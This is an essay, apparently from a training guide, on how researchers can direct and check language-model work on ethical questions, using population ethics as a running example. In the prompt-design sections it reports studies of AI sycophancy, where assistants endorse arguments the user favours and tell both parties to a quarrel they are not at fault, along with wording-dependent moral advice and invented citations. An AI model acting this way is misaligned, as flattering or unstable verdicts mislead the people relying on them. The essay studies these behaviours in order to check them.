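# Training researchers to direct and check AI work on ethical questions

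## What supervising AI work in ethics involves

Ethical inquiry is reasoned work on what is right, good or valuable, including the theory behind such judgments. Philosophers do it mostly by writing arguments and answering one another's objections. Some now give part of that work to language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. This training lets them write fluent prose on almost any subject. They can draft an argument, list objections to it or summarise a debate.

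Someone has to set the AI system's question and judge its output. That person is the supervisor, which here does not mean an academic who oversees a student. The supervisor does not have to write any of the output, but she is responsible for whatever she believes, teaches or publishes because of it.

### Five pages on a life barely worth living

Suppose a researcher works in population ethics, the branch of ethics about how many people there should be and how well their lives should go. She asks a language model whether it is wrong to create a life barely worth living, meaning one with slightly more good than bad for the person who lives it. A minute later she has five polished pages, with definitions, the names of the main authors and answers to two objections. The conclusion is that creating such a life is not wrong, and she must now decide what to believe.

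Her first job is to dig the argument out of the prose. An argument, in the philosopher's sense, is a conclusion together with the premises that someone gives for it. This one might run as follows:

1. Creating a person wrongs her only if her life is worse for her than never existing.
2. A life barely worth living is not worse for the person who lives it than never existing.
3. So creating a person with such a life does not wrong her.
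4. So creating a person with such a life is not wrong.

An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are all true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The step from 1 and 2 to 3 is valid, but a critic can dispute its soundness by rejecting premise 1, because parents who create a child in order to sell it arguably wrong the child, even if its life turns out to be worth having. The step from 3 to 4 is not valid without two more premises, which a fluent five-page argument can easily omit: that the act wrongs nobody else, and that an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody.

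Words can also change meaning between premises. "Worth living" sometimes means "worth continuing", as when someone with a painful illness still prefers to go on. It can also mean "worth starting", a different and perhaps more demanding judgment. If premise 2 seems obvious on the first reading but the argument depends on the second, the argument fails even though each sentence looks fine.

To test the hidden premise that wrong acts must have victims, she might use a thought experiment, an imagined case that shows what a principle implies. Derek Parfit made one kind famous in the 1980s. A woman who conceives now will have a child with a serious illness but a life worth living. If she waits two months, she will have a different, healthy child. Conceiving now is not worse for the sick child, who would otherwise never exist, but many readers judge that the woman ought to wait. If they are right,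 an act can be wrong without having a victim.

The researcher can now give up the principle, or keep it and revise her judgment about the woman. John Rawls called this method reflective equilibrium. It involves adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit one another. It is probably the closest thing ethics has to a standard procedure, but two careful people can use it and reach different conclusions.

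All this takes far longer than reading five pages, so people are tempted to skip it. The tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking is called automation bias.

### The missing answer key

In some other fields, researchers can check AI work with the help of an answer key, meaning an independent way to establish which answer is correct. Mathematicians have proof checkers such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Programmers have test suites, which run code on many inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. A test suite covers only the cases its writer thought of, and a proof checker needs a proof in a formal language, but either can reject a wrong answer even when it is well written.

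Such tools also shape the systems themselves. A mathematician who works in AI explains how in the comment thread under Daniel Kaufman's *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026). A language model first learns to produce coherent language from a large amount of text. Post-training then shapes how it answers, including the moral views it states. Developers give the model a task, let it make several attempts, grade each one and reinforce the best. This method suits mathematics and code because a program can do the grading. For philosophy, the closest substitute the commenter knows of is a second language model as judge. The commenter believes this helps only a little, because models evaluate informal writing about as well as they produce it. This is one practitioner's informal account, and the commenter adds that the leading laboratories keep the details largely secret.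 If it is roughly right, our researcher can infer little about the quality of a system's ethics from its skill at mathematics.

The same commenter notes that AI systems deny being conscious because companies train them to. Likewise, an AI's confident moral verdict may partly reflect its developer's choices, and not only the arguments the AI gives for it.

People who lack an answer key usually turn to experts, but experts in ethics disagree. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes alone, and deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when their outcomes are better, have disagreed for centuries, and able people on each side know the other side's arguments well. Whether a specialist accepts or rejects the conclusion of the five pages therefore doesn't settle whether they contain a mistake.

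Some parts of the text have answers that the researcher can check. She can look up whether a cited article exists and whether its author held the view in question. She can also translate steps 1 to 3 into logical notation and use a program to confirm that they are valid. But most of the dispute is about whether premise 1 is true, which no program can confirm, and whether the translation kept the sense of "worth living", which someone still has to judge.

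### No agreed account of good method

Even without an answer key, a good account of method would help. A scientist can judge whether a colleague ran an experiment properly without knowing what the result should be. Wei Dai, whom Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* introduces as a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has argued for years that philosophy has no comparable account of its method. His subject is metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people should do it.

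Dai, in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), calls philosophy in a sense the opposite of mathematics. A proof ends a mathematical debate, perhaps after a round or two of finding and repairing flaws, but there may be no fixed number of rounds of argument and counterargument that settles a philosophical one. He compares the process to a variant of the Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, that can edit its earlier output. The machine solves a problem if it eventually stops editing and the final text is correct, but someone watching it cannot know whether the current text is final. The researcher is in much the same position, because the two objections in her five pages may be the last serious ones, or someone may raise a third next year.

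He also breaks philosophical reasoning into three activities. People propose ideas and arguments, they evaluate them, and what they learn changes some hidden state that affects how they later do both. A developer might hope to train a machine only on evaluation and then search for whatever scores best. Dai doubts this is safe, because people's proposals provide too little data to learn from and nobody can observe the hidden state. His argument concerns machines, but it also applies to training human supervisors. If part of a good philosopher's judgment depends on a state she cannot describe, she cannot give a beginner a complete checklist.

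Five years later, Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compared philosophy to a weakness of image generators at that time, which drew people with six fingers. People could easily check the hands, and developers could always photograph more of them. For philosophy, he wrote, good training data are scarce and slow to produce, nobody has a good explicit understanding of the principles, and it is not easy to tell how well anyone is solving the problem. He later added that the hands had become a lot better, which fits his diagnosis, since feedback on hands was easy to get.

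One commenter objected that people would notice if AI systems were bad at philosophy and would not rely on them, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. But bad mathematics is much easier to notice than bad philosophy, so the comparison assumes what is in dispute. The commenter's stronger point was that telling good work from work that merely looks good is a general problem, which also arises for economic policy, and he or she asked why philosophy should be singled out. Dai answered that a society can probably recover from a bad economic policy, and that he fears people would have no defence against bad philosophical arguments from systems optimised for persuasion. He had already claimed in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right.

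There may be no correct method of doing philosophy. A reader of Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) suggested this, comparing ways of doing philosophy to preferences, and Dai agreed that it was possible. A researcher can check AI work without settling the question, because a missing premise or a word that changes meaning partway through an argument is a fault on any view of philosophy that takes arguments seriously.

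*Can AI do philosophy?*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful. He accepts that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable, but argues that people know many unverifiable things, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with every appearance of age. A machine might imitate whatever lets people know such things. He thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. One method, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is to build systems that reason in different ways, see which does best on questions with checkable answers, and then trust that system on the rest. He concedes that in ethics good reasoning may not be enough without the right starting intuitions. This weakens the proposal, because a record of accurate forecasts would not show whether a system is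 right about premise 1. His impression, which is not based on measurement, is that present systems answer philosophical questions worse than doctoral students but better than most undergraduates.

### What machines could add

Clay and Ontiveros make the fullest case for philosophers using these systems despite such doubts, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI* (2023). They ask the reader to imagine that every book, article and notebook has disappeared. Philosophy would be far worse off, because writing freed philosophers from depending on memory and let them respond to thinkers who had died. They contend that AI tools could matter to philosophy on a similar scale.

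They argue that philosophers with suitable tools would be significantly better at finding alternatives to their own positions, locating relevant literature, detecting errors in their reasoning, having new thoughts, framing worthwhile questions and justifying claims. People who are better at these tasks are more likely to reach true views, or at least to get closer to them, which is philosophical progress on one common definition.

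They describe six kinds of tool, ranging from the mundane to the speculative. The first recommends reading or ideas, and the second summarises a literature. The third would map how propositions bear on one another, so our researcher could see what her verdict on barely good lives implies for other questions, such as whether an enormous population of people with such lives would be better than a small, flourishing one. The fourth would simulate an opponent. The fifth would translate ordinary sentences into formal logic, and the sixth would reason from the result, which could expose invalid steps and equivocations.

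The first step of this argument rests on illustrations. Clay and Ontiveros print a competent answer by GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, to a question about God and the problem of evil, but they report no trial comparing philosophers who have such tools with philosophers who do not. A tool that flags errors will also flag some things that are not errors, and its user has to be able to tell them apart. The leading case for machine help is therefore also a case for skilled supervision, because Clay and Ontiveros write that when a system reports that one proposition supports another, philosophers must assess whether it does. They expect people and machines to work together usefully as they do in chess partnerships, where a program suggests moves and a person chooses among them. They add that confidence in one output differs from confidence that a system will be reliably right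 across many domains, and that the second kind needs separate study.

The research group AI Impacts reported in *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (2024) that the competition received 90 entries. Two of the judges urged people to read one of the top prize-winners very critically.

### Whether to delegate the work at all

Daniel Kaufman thinks the enthusiasts have misunderstood philosophy. He complains that they treat it as a way to accumulate important truths, so that only the result matters and not how someone reached it. He argues that the great disputes, including the one between consequentialists and deontologists, remain unresolved, and that supposedly refuted theories keep coming back. In his view, value, obligation and virtue presuppose human feelings and perceptions, which software lacks. He places philosophy closer to literature than to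 science because it matters whose voice is speaking and what history lies behind it. He also sees philosophy as a conversation, and he is scathing about well-placed philosophers who have two dozen colleagues down the corridor but prefer to work alone with a chatbot. He renewed his criticism in the thread after a philosopher who had published an AI-written article in a journal declared that AI systems can now do philosophy.

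In the comments, David Wallace called the endless disagreement a selection effect. Philosophers once asked whether matter is made of atoms and whether the complexity of living things implies a designer. Once people made real progress on such questions, the questions moved into separate sciences, leaving philosophy with the unsettled ones. Wallace's example of progress in ethics was the rejection of the claim that chattel slavery is good. Another reader doubted that philosophers deserve the credit for that and warned that a moral consensus can reverse. Wallace's examples from physics and biology are much stronger than his ethical one, but they give little guidance on when, if ever, a question in population ethics might be settled.

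A. B. Jimenez-Cordero argued that philosophy accumulates results, including knowledge of which arguments fail and why, even if it doesn't accumulate truths. For example, philosophers may not know which theory of mind is correct, but they know that behaviourism, which identifies mental states with dispositions to behave, has trouble with Hilary Putnam's imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain and never show it. Much of the work of reaching such results is trying one objection after another against a claim, and Jimenez-Cordero expects machines to excel at it. Another commenter made a similar point about small truths of the form "this large view has that unexpected consequence". The commenter asked what philosophy is for if it doesn't contain even these truths, and why AI couldn't help find them if it does.

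I think these two replies don't depend on how the major disputes turn out, and they give the researcher a modest but solid gain from her five pages. She may have no good reason to accept that creating a barely good life is permissible, but she can still learn, and check for herself, that it is permissible if premises 1 and 2 are true, the act wrongs nobody else, and every wrong act has a victim.

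Kaufman answered that he had never denied progress, only the kind of progress that many philosophers imagine. The replies also don't refute his point about conversation. Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin observed in the thread that working through a problem may be valuable to the philosopher who does it, whatever the result is worth to readers, and someone who delegates the thinking loses that value even if the result is excellent. This counts against handing the whole inquiry to a machine, but much less against a researcher who analyzes the argument herself and then argues about it with colleagues.

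To do that well, she needs four skills. She has to decide which parts of the work to give the system and word the question carefully, since "is it wrong?" and "would it make the world worse?" may have different answers. She has to find errors, including ones that are easy to miss, like the shift in the meaning of "worth living". She has to resist arguments that are better written than reasoned. And she has to know enough about machine learning to judge what a system's answer is evidence of.

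## Dividing the work and posing the question

In the summer of 2026, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article that its editors knew a language model had mostly written. The model was Anthropic's Claude, and the human author was Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. Goldstein publicly explained who had done what, so his article is a good example of how a supervisor can divide the work.

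### Goldstein's article

In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* (2026), a guest post on the philosophy news blog Daily Nous, Goldstein compares himself to a heavy-handed supervisor who writes a paper with a doctoral student. He supplied the thesis, focused the topic and developed some of the arguments. He also edited some of Claude's prose, corrected some errors and approved the drafts, while Claude did the rest of the work.

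The journal listed Goldstein as the only author and mentioned Claude in the acknowledgments. Svensson (2026) reports in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* (Swedish for "Should philosophers use more AI?") that the editor in chief, Jason Brennan, said by email that the publisher, Wiley, doesn't allow anyone to name an AI system as an author. Goldstein also included a report on how he and Claude had worked together. In the blog post he gave other philosophers eight tips and urged them to use AI more. By late September the post had drawn more than 340 comments, some of them furious. Many critics called the article wordy, complicated and clumsily written, but Svensson replies that such writing was already common in philosophy.

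Publication is only weak evidence that the article is good. The editors knew how Goldstein had produced it, and *Philosophically speaking* (Linacre, 2026) reports that they published it partly to start a debate. Nobody can compare it with the article Goldstein would have written alone. Two philosophers in Singapore have since launched a contest for essays written mainly by AI, which may be more informative.

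A language model also differs from a doctoral student in an important way. A good student who spends a year on her supervisor's thesis may come to think it false, and may tell him. A language model asked to defend a thesis will usually do so, and would probably have defended the opposite thesis too. Goldstein's procedure therefore suits a philosopher who already has a view and wants to work it out in detail. The researcher from the previous section, who has five pages on lives barely worth living, doesn't yet know what to believe. If she starts by giving the model a conclusion, she learns almost nothing about whether it is true from getting a fluent argument for it.

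### Why the journal changed its policy

In August, after the debate over Goldstein's article, the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored content, as Daily Nous reported in *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* (2026). Seth Lazar, an associate editor at the journal, explained the decision. Journals spread new knowledge, and they also identify and credential talented researchers. Lazar wrote that people have many other ways to share knowledge but few ways to credential researchers.

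This argument would hold even if Claude filled journals with excellent philosophy articles, because a hiring committee would learn little from them about the people whose names were on them. Journals are also under practical pressure, since AI-generated submissions have flooded some of them, as Weinberg (2026) notes in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*.

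In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt defend the opposite policy. They ask the reader to imagine refereeing a superbly written article that summarises the literature accurately, identifies a problem and solves it in a new way. They think journals should publish such work even when a machine wrote it, provided at least one human sponsors the manuscript. They reject the objections that this would crash the academic job market and discourage people from doing philosophy. But their case rests mainly on the first of Lazar's two functions. A profession could accept both arguments by publishing sponsored AI papers somewhere that doesn't count towards anyone's career.

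In *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), published on Daily Nous, Eric Schwitzgebel gives a different reason to care who wrote a text. When an expert chooses to write something, her choice is evidence that the view deserves attention, and he argues that this holds even if a machine could have produced the same words. Publication in a journal adds evidence of the same kind, because several experts judged the article worth printing. Our researcher's five pages on barely good lives come with no such evidence, because the system would have written five pages on any topic, whereas a colleague would first have decided that she had something to say.

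The journal *Ethics* announced its own rules on AI in December 2025. According to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, AI tools can't be authors or co-authors because they can't take responsibility, and human authors must answer for every assertion and argument, and for every source they cite or fail to cite. That is a reasonable standard for a supervisor even if she never publishes. She can delegate a great deal, but she has to be able to defend the result without relying on the AI's say-so.

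### What to keep and what to hand over

A simple test is whether she can check a piece of work with much less effort than it would take to do it. Objections usually pass this test. It may take her a week to think of a new objection to premise 1 (that creating a person wrongs them only if their life is worse for them than never existing), but she can read ten objections and throw out eight in an afternoon. A bad objection does little harm if she recognises it.

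Writing variants of a view also passes the test. In a comment on Kaufman's article, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero described this work as changing one part of a theory and checking the new version against a list of requirements. An AI system can write twenty versions of premise 1, and the researcher can test each against a few cases.

Summaries are harder to classify. She can't tell whether a summary of an article is faithful without reading the article, so the system saves her time only when she is deciding which articles to read. Judging whether premise 1 is true fails the test completely, because she can't check a verdict on it without thinking it through herself. Choosing the question fails too, because if she lets the system decide that the important issue is whether the child is wronged, she may never ask whether an act can be wrong without wronging anybody.

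Some tasks that pass the test still benefit the person who does them. Michel Xhignesse pointed out in the same thread that research assistants who do dull work, such as building a bibliography from clues like "Chomsky 1996", are also learning the trade. Kaufman was angry that one enthusiast saw no difference between using AI and employing graduate assistants or talking to colleagues. An established researcher loses little by delegating a bibliography, but a student may miss the practice that would have taught her which sources matter.

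### The first prompt

Our researcher typed "Is it wrong to create a life barely worth living?" This works as a seminar title but is a poor instruction for a language model, because almost every word in it could mean several things, and a fluent answer rarely shows which meanings it relies on.

Asking better questions takes practice, and questions with obvious answers can provide some of it. Linacre recalls a moral philosophy class that seriously discussed whether natural parents are the right people to bring up children. He writes that even if the answer is plainly yes, building a response develops critical skills and uncovers things the students had not understood.

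Better evidence comes from outside ethics. *Teaching Students to Generate Questions* (1996), by Barak Rosenshine, Carla Meister and Saul Chapman, reviews studies in which teachers taught students to ask questions about what they read. The students then understood new texts better than untrained students did. The median gain was 0.36 standard deviations on standardised tests and 0.86 on tests the experimenters wrote, so the size of the benefit depended heavily on the measure. The studies suggest that asking questions is a skill with some general use, but they concern reading comprehension and don't show that the students could have written a good prompt about procreation.

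### Fixing the terms

She starts with the word "wrong". The system could take the question to be whether the act is morally impermissible, whether it wrongs the child, or whether it makes the world worse. These questions can have different answers: breaking a promise to a friend to save a stranger's life can wrong the friend and still be permissible. She decides to ask about permissibility.

"Create" could refer to a couple who conceive or to a government that subsidises large families. She chooses the couple, because the government case involves duties to citizens that would complicate the question. She also defines "barely worth living" in the prompt, and has to do so carefully because a definition can settle the question by itself. If she defined a life worth living as one that it is permissible to start, the system could give her a valid argument that only restates her definition.

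The original question also left out the alternative. A couple who could have a happier child by waiting are in Parfit's case. A couple whose only alternative is to have no child are in a different position, but a writer can easily borrow the reader's reaction to one case and apply it to the other. She asks about the second couple and adds that nobody else gains or loses. The new prompt reads:

*A couple can either have no child or conceive a child whose life will contain slightly more good than bad for that child. The choice makes no difference to anyone else. Is it morally permissible for them to conceive?*

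This version makes it much harder to change the subject between premises. It also closes one of the gaps in the original argument, since the act now wrongs no third party. But no real couple is in this situation. Real children have siblings, grandparents and neighbours, so she will have to bring other people back into the argument before she draws any practical conclusion.

### Separating facts from moral claims

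Suppose the system illustrates its answer with a child who has a severe disability. It has made a factual claim about how well such children's lives go, and that claim may be badly wrong. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed people with serious and persistent disabilities for *The Disability Paradox* (1999). More than half said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outside observers would have expected otherwise. A text that uses disability as its standard example of a barely good life may therefore rest on a common mistake, which moral reasoning alone would not reveal.

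She therefore asks about the facts separately: what do people in the relevant condition report about their lives, and which surveys collected those reports? She can look up the answer, which matters because language models sometimes invent citations.

A third question, whether people's ratings of their lives show how good those lives are, lies between the factual question and the moral one. People may rate their lives highly because their lives are good, or because they have lowered their expectations. Philosophers who identify wellbeing with satisfaction will treat the ratings as nearly decisive, but those who think some things are good for a person whether or not she wants them will not. If the researcher leaves this question out, the system can go from "these people report being satisfied" to "these lives are worth starting" in a single sentence, without stating the contested theory of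 wellbeing it relies on.

### Saying what would count as an answer

A good survey counts as an answer to the factual part. On the moral part, Bentham's Bulldog seems right that nobody can generally verify the conclusion, so a researcher who asks for the correct verdict couldn't recognise it. She can instead ask for things she can check, such as a set of premises from which the verdict follows, with none left unstated, or a list of what each principle implies about other cases.

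She might ask the system to compare three principles:

- **Victim principle:** an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody, and creating a person wrongs her only if her life is worse for her than never existing.
- **Total principle:** an act is wrong if and only if some other available act would leave more wellbeing in total.
- **Minimum principle:** it is wrong to create a person whose life will fall below a decent minimum, which lies well above the point where good and bad balance.

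The table shows what they imply, if nobody except the child is affected.

| Case | Victim principle | Total principle | Minimum principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a wretched life instead of having no child | Can be wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Conceiving a sick child now instead of a healthy one later | Not wrong | Wrong | Depends on where the minimum lies |
| Having no child when a happy one was possible | Not wrong | Wrong | No objection |
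| Creating a barely good life instead of having no child | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |

A careful reader can check each entry in a minute or two. The victim principle and the total principle both imply that the couple in the prompt may have the child, but for opposite reasons. Under the victim principle, having the child is permissible because nobody has a complaint, while under the total principle it is compulsory because the slight surplus of good is a gain. Citing supporters of both principles as if they strengthened each other would be misleading, because at least one of the principles is false.

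Each principle in the table has a problem. The victim principle can't explain why the woman in Parfit's case should wait. The total principle implies that a couple who choose to stay childless do wrong. The minimum principle needs a minimum and a reason for setting it there, and a very high one would forbid many ordinary parents from having children. Before she reads any more output, the researcher writes down that she would move towards rejecting premise 1 if she found a principle that forbids creating barely good lives, allows ordinary parents to have children and doesn't simply stipulate a line between the two. If she writes this down first, she will find it harder to convince herself later that whatever output she got was what she wanted.

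### Hiding one's own view

A natural way to begin is to ask, "I'm writing a paper that defends creating barely good lives. Is the argument sound?" This wording suggests that the user favors the argument, which can lead the system to agree. Researchers have repeatedly found sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the view a user seems to hold, in AI systems.

Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), asked five AI assistants to comment on texts that included arguments. The assistants were more positive about an argument when the user said he liked it, and more negative about the same argument when he said he disliked it. Developers train assistants partly on people's judgments about which of two answers is better, and the researchers found that an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's views. Some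 of the preference for agreement may therefore come from the raters.

Those assistants are old, but later ones have had the same problem, including on moral questions. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *ELEPHANT* (2025), described personal conflicts to 11 models from each side in turn, as if the user were the person on that side. In 48% of cases the models told both the person at fault and the person who had been wronged that they were not in the wrong. These were everyday quarrels, where the user may want comfort, and a system might respond differently to a philosopher asking about an abstract principle. But a supervisor loses nothing by leaving out her opinion, so she has little reason to risk including it.

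She deletes "defends" and presents the argument as one that some philosophers accept and others reject. She starts a new conversation, because earlier messages may have revealed her view, and turns off any feature that lets the system remember previous chats. She also avoids suggesting that the argument fails. The request "Find the fatal flaw in this argument" presupposes a flaw, and a system that tends to go along with its user may supply one. She instead asks, "Does the conclusion follow from the premises, and if not, which step fails?", which allows the answer that the argument is valid.

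A researcher may find it harder than she expects to hide her own view from a model. *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a preprint in which language models tried to identify writers from a single text. The best model identified who had written 56% of the confidential peer reviews and gave the right username for 31% of the Reddit comments. A model does this more easily when its training data included the writer's earlier work. If our researcher has published on population ethics and pastes in her own draft, a system might recognise her style and infer her position. The experiment showed that models can identify authors on request, but it didn't test whether they flatter the authors they recognise. Still, a well-known author would be wise to submit a bare list of premises instead of her own prose.

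### Asking for the best case on each side

Without revealing her own view, she asks the system for the strongest argument that it is permissible for the couple to conceive and, in a separate conversation, for the strongest argument that it is not. If she asks for both at once, the system is likely to write a balanced essay in which the second argument is mostly a reply to the first. Separate requests let the system build each argument from its own premises.

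The case against conceiving could start from the role of parents, without mentioning harm, and hold that people who choose to become parents owe a child more than a slight surplus of good over bad. This would challenge premise 1, since someone can owe another person more than an existence that isn't worse than nothing. Both objections in her original five pages accepted the framework of the argument they attacked, and this one might never have appeared.

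She then gives each argument to a fresh conversation and asks which premise an informed opponent would most likely reject. For the argument from parental roles, the reply might be that an obligation to a child presupposes that the child exists, so if the couple don't conceive, they haven't failed to give anyone a good life. The defender can answer that the obligation is conditional: if you have a child, you must be able to give her a decent life. The researcher now knows which premise the two sides really disagree about.

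The system will probably write equally polished cases for both sides whatever their merits, so equal polish doesn't mean the question is evenly balanced. And in a dispute with more than two sides, asking for "both sides" would exclude some. The table already contains two arguments for the conclusion that the couple may conceive.

### Rewording the question and running it again

Wording matters even when the user's opinion is well hidden. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several language models' answers to realistic moral dilemmas with people's. Their first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. In dilemmas that set good consequences against moral rules, the models showed a stronger preference for doing nothing, known as omission bias, than the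 people did.

In a second study, with 474 people, the researchers worded the question in two ways, so that "yes" to one version meant the same as "no" to the other. Most of the models leaned towards "no" whichever version they got, so they reversed their advice when only the wording had changed. The human participants showed no such bias. A third study found both effects again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. In a fourth, the researchers compared models before and after the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this stage was the likely source. This evidence is unusually direct for our purposes because the questions were moral, although the models were asked for practical advice rather than philosophy. Newer models may have smaller or different biases, so the researcher should test the system she is using.

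She can do this with two prompts. One asks "Is it wrong for the couple to conceive?" and the other asks "Is it permissible for the couple to conceive?" A consistent system that gives definite answers must answer yes to one and no to the other. If it answers no to both, the answers contradict each other, and either one alone would have reflected the wording of her question more than the ethics of procreation.

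Omission bias needs a different test, which compares two versions of the case. In one version the couple use contraception and will conceive only if they stop, and in the other they will conceive unless they start. The child, the life and the alternative are the same in both, but only the first version requires an action to conceive. If the verdict changes between versions, she should ask why. The change is not necessarily a mistake, because some philosophers think that doing something differs morally from allowing it to happen. But this distinction was not part of the original argument, so an answer that depends on it should include it as an explicit premise.

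Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and one run of each wording isn't enough. Suppose she runs each prompt five times in separate conversations, and five of the ten answers favour the couple. If wording had no effect, all five would come from the same wording less than 1% of the time, so that result would be hard to explain as luck. But a split at least as uneven as four to one would happen by chance about 21% of the time. Someone who tried each version once or twice could easily see an effect that isn't there or miss a real one.

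Rerunning the question can show her which answers are too unstable to take seriously, but a verdict that stays the same may still be false. If the system's developer trained it to be permissive about procreation, for example, it may give the permissive answer however the question is worded.

After these changes, the original question has become six:

1. What do people in a specified condition report about the quality of their lives, and which studies asked them?
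2. Which theories of wellbeing would count a life with those reports as slightly good for the person who lives it?
3. From which premises does it follow that the couple may conceive, and, in a separate conversation, from which does it follow that they may not?
4. What does each principle used in those arguments imply about a wretched life, about waiting for a healthier child and about staying childless?
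5. Does the answer change if the couple could have a different, happier child instead?
6. Does it change if other people bear some of the cost?

She doesn't need all six every time. If she only wants to know whether the original argument is valid, the third is enough. But for a paper about what real couples should do, she needs the first and the last, which the original five pages didn't cover.

### Keeping a record

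Philosophers already use AI in published work, often without readers knowing. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Max Noichl of Utrecht estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, though he notes that the figure depends on the detection software and on how many false alarms one accepts. Disclosure seems much rarer. A study of academic publishing in general, whose abstract Price (2026) posted under the title *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge*, found that only 76 of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 explicitly disclosed AI use, although most of the journals in the study required disclosure. The two figures come from different fields and methods, but the gap is so large that many authors must be using AI without disclosing it.

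Michele Loi (2025) argues in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* that academic publishing requires authors to disclose machine help, but readers think less of work that had substantial help. The authors with the most to disclose therefore have the strongest reason not to. Loi proposes a separate venue, outside the usual competition for prestige, where disclosure would be compulsory and authors would document their work well enough for reviewers to try to reproduce it. This would reduce the penalty for disclosure, but perhaps also the reward for publishing, since young philosophers need prestige to get jobs. Goldstein disclosed everything in a traditional journal, and the reaction to his article suggests that Loi is right about the penalty.

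Honest authors may also be unsure what to disclose. The journal *Ethics* requires them to state which tools they used and how. In a comment on the Daily Nous announcement, Kenny Easwaran wrote that he still wasn't sure how to interpret this. He had first read the policy as treating any sentence copied from a language model as plagiarism, but later saw that it needn't cover an author who writes a rough twelve-sentence paragraph and has a system tighten it to four sentences.

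A record made during the work avoids most of this uncertainty, because the author can decide later how much of it to publish. Our researcher notes the name and version of the model, the date, the exact wording of each prompt and how many times she ran it. She also keeps the answers she rejected. If she ran a prompt ten times and used the one answer that suited her, a reader who sees only that answer will think the system's support was much stronger than it was. She marks which sentences in her paper came from the system and which claims she checked herself.

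Even with the record, someone else may not get the same text, because answers vary and companies replace their models. But a reader can still use the record to check whether the prompt revealed the author's opinion and to put the same questions to another system.

It also helps to record the reasoning itself. Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building a system called Pensatura that does this automatically. According to Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, the system records each argument's premises and a claim about how they support the conclusion, and that claim can also be challenged. It also separates what an author actually argued from later improvements. Pensatura is a working prototype, so far limited to philosophical questions about AI research, and this description comes from its developers.

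A researcher can do much the same in an ordinary document. She writes the two premises missing from the original five pages next to the step from "does not wrong her" to "is not wrong". If she later decides that the woman in Parfit's case ought to wait, she can see at once which of her conclusions she has to give up.

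## Finding errors in machine-written moral arguments

Once a researcher has written down an argument's premises, she can look for mistakes in it. She has no answer key for the conclusion, but people who disagree about the conclusion can often agree about the mistakes. Someone who thinks euthanasia is permissible and someone who thinks it is murder can both see that an article about it cites a survey that doesn't exist.

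Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) build on the same idea in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected 951 critiques of short texts, many of them philosophical, and rated each one by hand. They argue that people can evaluate arguments with less controversy than conclusions, especially when they know what each side has already said. For example, utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, faces problems if the amounts of wellbeing are infinite. But if a utilitarian has said she is discussing only finite cases, this objection is nearly irrelevant, and her opponents can admit that without becoming utilitarians.

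### Seven common errors

The examples in this table are made up.

| Error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A term changes meaning | A longer life is in a fish's interest. So fish take an interest in their future, and killing one frustrates its desires. | "In its interest" means "good for it", while "take an interest" means "care about". |
| A hidden moral premise | Genetic screening would reduce the number of children born deaf. So prospective parents ought to use it. | The argument needs the premise that parents ought to avoid having deaf children. |
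| A conclusion stronger than its premises | Some charities waste most of the money they receive. So nobody has a duty to give to charity. | Other charities may use the money well. |
| A thought experiment that differs from the target case | You may kill an attacker to save your own life. So an army may bomb a city to save its soldiers. | Most people in the city aren't attacking anyone. |
| A principle with unchecked implications | It is always wrong to make someone believe something false. So doctors must never prescribe placebos. | The principle also forbids bluffing at poker. |
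| A misdescribed opponent | Consequentialists want us to calculate the results of every act in advance. Nobody has time for that, so they are mistaken. | Most consequentialists offer a test of which acts are right, not a routine for making decisions. |
| An invented or misused source | A national survey found that most doctors support assisted dying. So the profession has reached a consensus. | The survey exists, but it only asked about switching off ventilators. |

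Hidden moral premises may be the hardest to spot, because a reader who already accepts the premise won't notice that the argument depends on it. Someone who thinks deafness is simply a misfortune may see no gap in the screening example, while many deaf readers would see it at once.

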